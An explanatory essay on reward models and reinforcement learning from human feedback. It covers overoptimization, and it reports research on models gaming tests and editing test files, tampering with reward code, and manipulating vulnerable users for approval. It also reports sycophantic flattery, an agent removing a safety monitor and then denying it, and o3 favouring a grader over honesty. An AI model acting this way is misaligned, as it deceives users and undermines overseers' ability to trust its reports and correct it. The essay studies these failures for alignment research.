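If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The formula assumes that people are noisily rational. A reward model can therefore treat a consistent error as a preference, like the assistant that watched Anna choose cake when she was in a hurry.

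Engineers then freeze the reward model and train the language model against it. In the loop that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the language model, π₀:

objective = average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

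The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its score:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ )

Suppose a bad kind of answer starts with a probability of 1%, and the reward model wrongly scores it 3 points above everything else. With λ = 1, its probability rises to 17%. If the error is 10 points, it rises to over 99%. The penalty limits the effect of small errors in the reward model but not of large ones.

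### Which ideal agents this resembles

A frozen reward model works much like Dewey's fixed utility function, applied to a history that contains only a prompt and an answer. It has no access to the world beyond that text. If an answer cites a court case, the score depends on how plausible the citation looks, so a convincing invented citation can score as high as a real one. The reward model is therefore more like the utility function of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, which depends only on observations, than like Hibbard's, which depends on a model of the world.

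Freezing the reward model also has an advantage. Nothing the language model writes can change the reward model, so the language model has no evidence to manipulate. Training is instead likely to find text that the reward model scores too highly.

That advantage disappears when developers collect new comparisons of the trained model's answers and use them to build the next reward model. The answers then affect the evidence about what people prefer, which makes influenceable learning possible. But training doesn't normally reinforce an answer for its effect on the next reward model, because the score comes from the current one. If raters have come to prefer a persuasive style after reading a lot of it, the next reward model will reflect that preference, even though training did not reward any answer for creating it. The incentive to influence people is much more direct when the reward comes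 from the person the model is talking to.

A single score also leaves out the uncertainty that a value learner would keep. This matters less when the language model has to answer immediately, since Dewey's formula also reduces all the candidate functions to one weighted average, and more when the model can ask a question first. Suppose a user asks for a report to be made "shorter", and is equally likely to mean a light trim or a one-page summary. A value learner would ask which, as the drone with the sandwich did, if asking was little trouble. A reward model scores the question based on its training data. If raters mostly compared finished reports, that score may be low, and training will teach the language model to guess.

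The score also doesn't show when an answer is unlike any in the comparisons. A value learner with little evidence would stay close to its starting beliefs, whereas a neural network might give such an answer almost any score.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Measuring how much harm this does requires a standard more reliable than the reward model, but collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

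The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

choosing the best of n answers: gain = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the first method, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, which gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 with about 150 answers and fall to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

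Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more.

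Random errors in the scores explain only part of the result. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 4 above average are then, on average, only 2 above average in true quality, because noise accounts for half of their lead. Choosing answers with higher scores would still improve true quality, but by less than the scores suggest. For true quality to fall, the reward model must make larger or more systematic errors on the answers that optimization favours.

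*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to apologize persistently, until training collapsed. People may have preferred apologetic answers in the training comparisons because an apology was the right response to those prompts. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a general form of this problem, in which a reward function mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else. A utility function learned from judgements that mix the two can then reward the means even where it no longer serves the end.

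Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

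### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their simplified model, the true quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of these answers relevant. After M comparisons, and with a limit of K on the KL divergence,

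gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The amount by which the best of many normal draws exceeds the average grows very slowly with the number of draws. If p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 4.5σ. With 100,000 comparisons, raising K above about 7.6 can't increase this limit, and in practice it risks over-optimizing.

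Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The close fit is a little surprising, because the theory assumes that knowing one answer's quality reveals nothing about another's, and reward models are useful only because they generalize between answers. As in the 2022 study, a large model stood in for people, so the results don't show how well the rule would fit human preferences.

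The limit applies to any policy that uses the comparisons, so an ideal value learner with the same data could not exceed it either. But its performance would level off instead of falling. Suppose the learner has accurate starting beliefs and scores each answer by its average value under the remaining candidate functions. The answer it picks is then worth, on average, exactly what it expects, so searching through more answers can't lower the average result. By this reasoning, the fall in the gold score shows that the proxies are overconfident, because they give some unusual answers scores that the evidence doesn't justify.

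One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three of them score a strange answer 12, 3 and 1, and an ordinary one 5, 5 and 4. The strange answer has the higher average, 5.3 against 4.7, but the lower minimum, 1 against 4. Training on the minimum therefore favours the ordinary answer. This is more cautious than Dewey's formula, which would use the average, but it will sometimes reject an unusual answer that is better.

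*PIRA* (2025) reports that combining reward models gives partial robustness, and that other methods of estimating uncertainty are often complex and hard to apply. One likely reason the protection is only partial is that the reward models learn from the same comparisons. If those comparisons favored apologies, all three models may score apologies highly, and their agreement will look like certainty. The pool then has the same defect as a value learner's pool that leaves out the correct function. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes a Bayesian reward model to address the problem.

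New comparisons can correct a shared mistake, because raters see the apologetic answers and reject them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. Retraining also removes the protection of a frozen reward model.

### Rewards from the people a model talks to

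Companies can get feedback cheaply by asking users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings modelled on practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

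A hypothetical example shows why training would produce this pattern. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 60% to 90% among the vulnerable 2% of users, but lowers it from 60% to 10% among everyone else. Average approval would be 60% for a model that manipulates no one, 11.6% for one that manipulates everyone, and 60.6% for one that manipulates only the vulnerable. Training would therefore favor the third model, and a developer who monitors average approval would see it rise by only 0.6 percentage points.

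The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would respond this way. User feedback can also cause trouble in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the incident doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

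Flattery can win approval without changing what a user wants, so it is closer to fooling a sensor than to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But if a company then treats the ratings as evidence about people's values, it will conclude that they value flattery.

### Gaming a test and changing it

For programming tasks, developers often use tests instead of a reward model. A language model can exploit the tests by writing code that passes them without solving the problem, or it can wirehead by changing the tests.

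*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that learned to do this. Redwood Research trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, whose parameters are public, on programming tasks in which the reward depended only on whether the tests accepted the solution. Both models learned to modify the test files after doing so by chance and being rewarded for it.

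It is less clear whether milder forms of gaming lead to tampering. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly sophisticated ways, from flattery about politics to altering a rubric. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had not seen in training. The model sometimes changed its reward, so milder gaming can generalize to tampering, but this happened in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials.

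A later Anthropic study, published in November 2025, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks used in the company's own training also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues suggest that when a reward conflicts with the developer's intentions, training pushes the model away from following them. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable can partly prevent the spread, because the rewarded behaviour then no longer conflicts with its instructions. They add that this approach can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

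The problem persists in more capable models. In pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation group METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, including attempts to extract information about hidden tests. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Neither case shows that the model was pursuing reward for its own sake, because removing an obstacle can also help a model finish its assigned task.

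### Whether trained models pursue reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer strictly, as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Getting a lot of reward is not enough to qualify. An agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it preferred getting the reward without eating pizza to eating pizza without getting the reward.

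By this definition, most of the misbehaviour above proves little, because a model can learn to exploit a test without representing reward at all. But unlike agents that start knowing nothing, language models have read a great deal about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore have thoughts such as "what will the grader check?" from the start, and training can reinforce those thoughts when they lead to higher scores.

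Some models do reason this way. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the scenario the model is in. It became more common as OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities. On an impossible programming task, it appeared in 62.1% of samples late in that training and in 58.3% of samples from the released model, which had also undergone safety training.

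In another test, which pressured the model to falsify records, the figure fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

When a language model mentions a grader, that is weak evidence that it is pursuing the grader's approval. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* records the objection that any capable language model will consider where its input probably came from. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) distinguishes mentioning a grader from pursuing its approval in cases where a user claims to be a grader. An automated judge records whether the model's reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. Even when the model gives the grader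 as a reason, that may not be what caused its answer.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to measure the cause directly. During ordinary training, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. Cohen's two readings of the number on the magic box present the same difficulty. The researchers distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed about its grader.

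One experiment used two copies of a model, each trained to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then use different quotation marks in code, the difference shows whose preference has more influence. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the models might have treated them as false or as part of a test. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't have worked, because a model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

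The researchers applied this method to four stages of o3's training, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence over the model grew relative to that of leadership, users and EU law. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, relative influence changed little. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

They also tested a choice with moral weight. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

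| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's apparent preference changed the early model's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late model's by 78. Redwood's test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b was also more sensitive to the grader's preference than the original. On a choice between two code styles, the average shift towards that preference rose from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

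These results are good evidence that beliefs about a grader can control what a trained model does, but they come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the method repeatedly to make it reliable, so a model that showed no effect could still be seeking reward.

The results don't quite meet the strict definition of a reward optimizer. A model that changes its quotation marks still completes the task, and one that breaks its promise is choosing the task over honesty. In a closer case, the user asked for an odd number, but other text showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 decided to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example for illustration. Across their tests of this kind, the two versions of o3 they examined chose actions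 aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases, which is too often to ignore but not often enough to count as "reliably".

Models don't always write down their reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represented easily hacked environments differently from others, and that its unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was helping to produce high scores.

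Nobody has established why these models try to satisfy the grader. They might value its approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid changes to some other goal. They might also have learned a general habit of finding out what is being checked. The first possibility is closest to AIXI, but all three could lead a model to behave differently once it believes that nobody is grading it. *Reward is not the optimization target* therefore seems right that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition produce reward maximizers, but the o3 results show that it can move a model in that direction.

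### Instructions as evidence of what people want

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new section explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of people's preferences.

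This resembles Dewey's value learner, which treats an instruction as evidence about the right utility function. Neither design values pleasing words for their own sake. The Spec says that a model that optimizes for immediate approval fails where its abilities are most needed. It also says that the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it, though it may take one when asked. A user's approval is then evidence of whether an answer helped, and flattery would make that evidence less reliable.

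The two differ in what the model may do with its conclusions. Suppose someone asks an assistant to send an angry email, and the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the person will regret it. If sending the email is worth −10 if the person regrets it and 2 if not, the expected value of sending it is −8.8. If not sending it is worth 0, a value learner that could only send or not send the email would refuse unless it thought the chance of regret was below one in six.

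The Spec rejects this. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages saying that the model may point out that the user might regret the email, but must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision already made. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would undermine human agency. An instruction therefore has authority and is not only information about what the user wants. The same principle applies to benefiting humanity, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously.

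A model shouldn't stop deferring just because it has become confident, which limits the damage if it has learned the wrong values. But this also means the model will sometimes carry out a request that it correctly predicts the user will regret.

Another new rule, relevant to reasoning about graders, is that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task appears to be part of a simulation, a training run or an evaluation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. A model that followed this rule could suspect it was being tested without becoming more reckless.

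However, the Spec only describes behaviour, which training still has to produce. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and is exploring new training methods. If a grader scores answers for how well they follow the Spec, a model that tries to do what people intend and one that tries to satisfy the grader will earn the same reward wherever the grader judges correctly. The late version of o3 kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an honesty test run under that belief would have made it look trustworthy.
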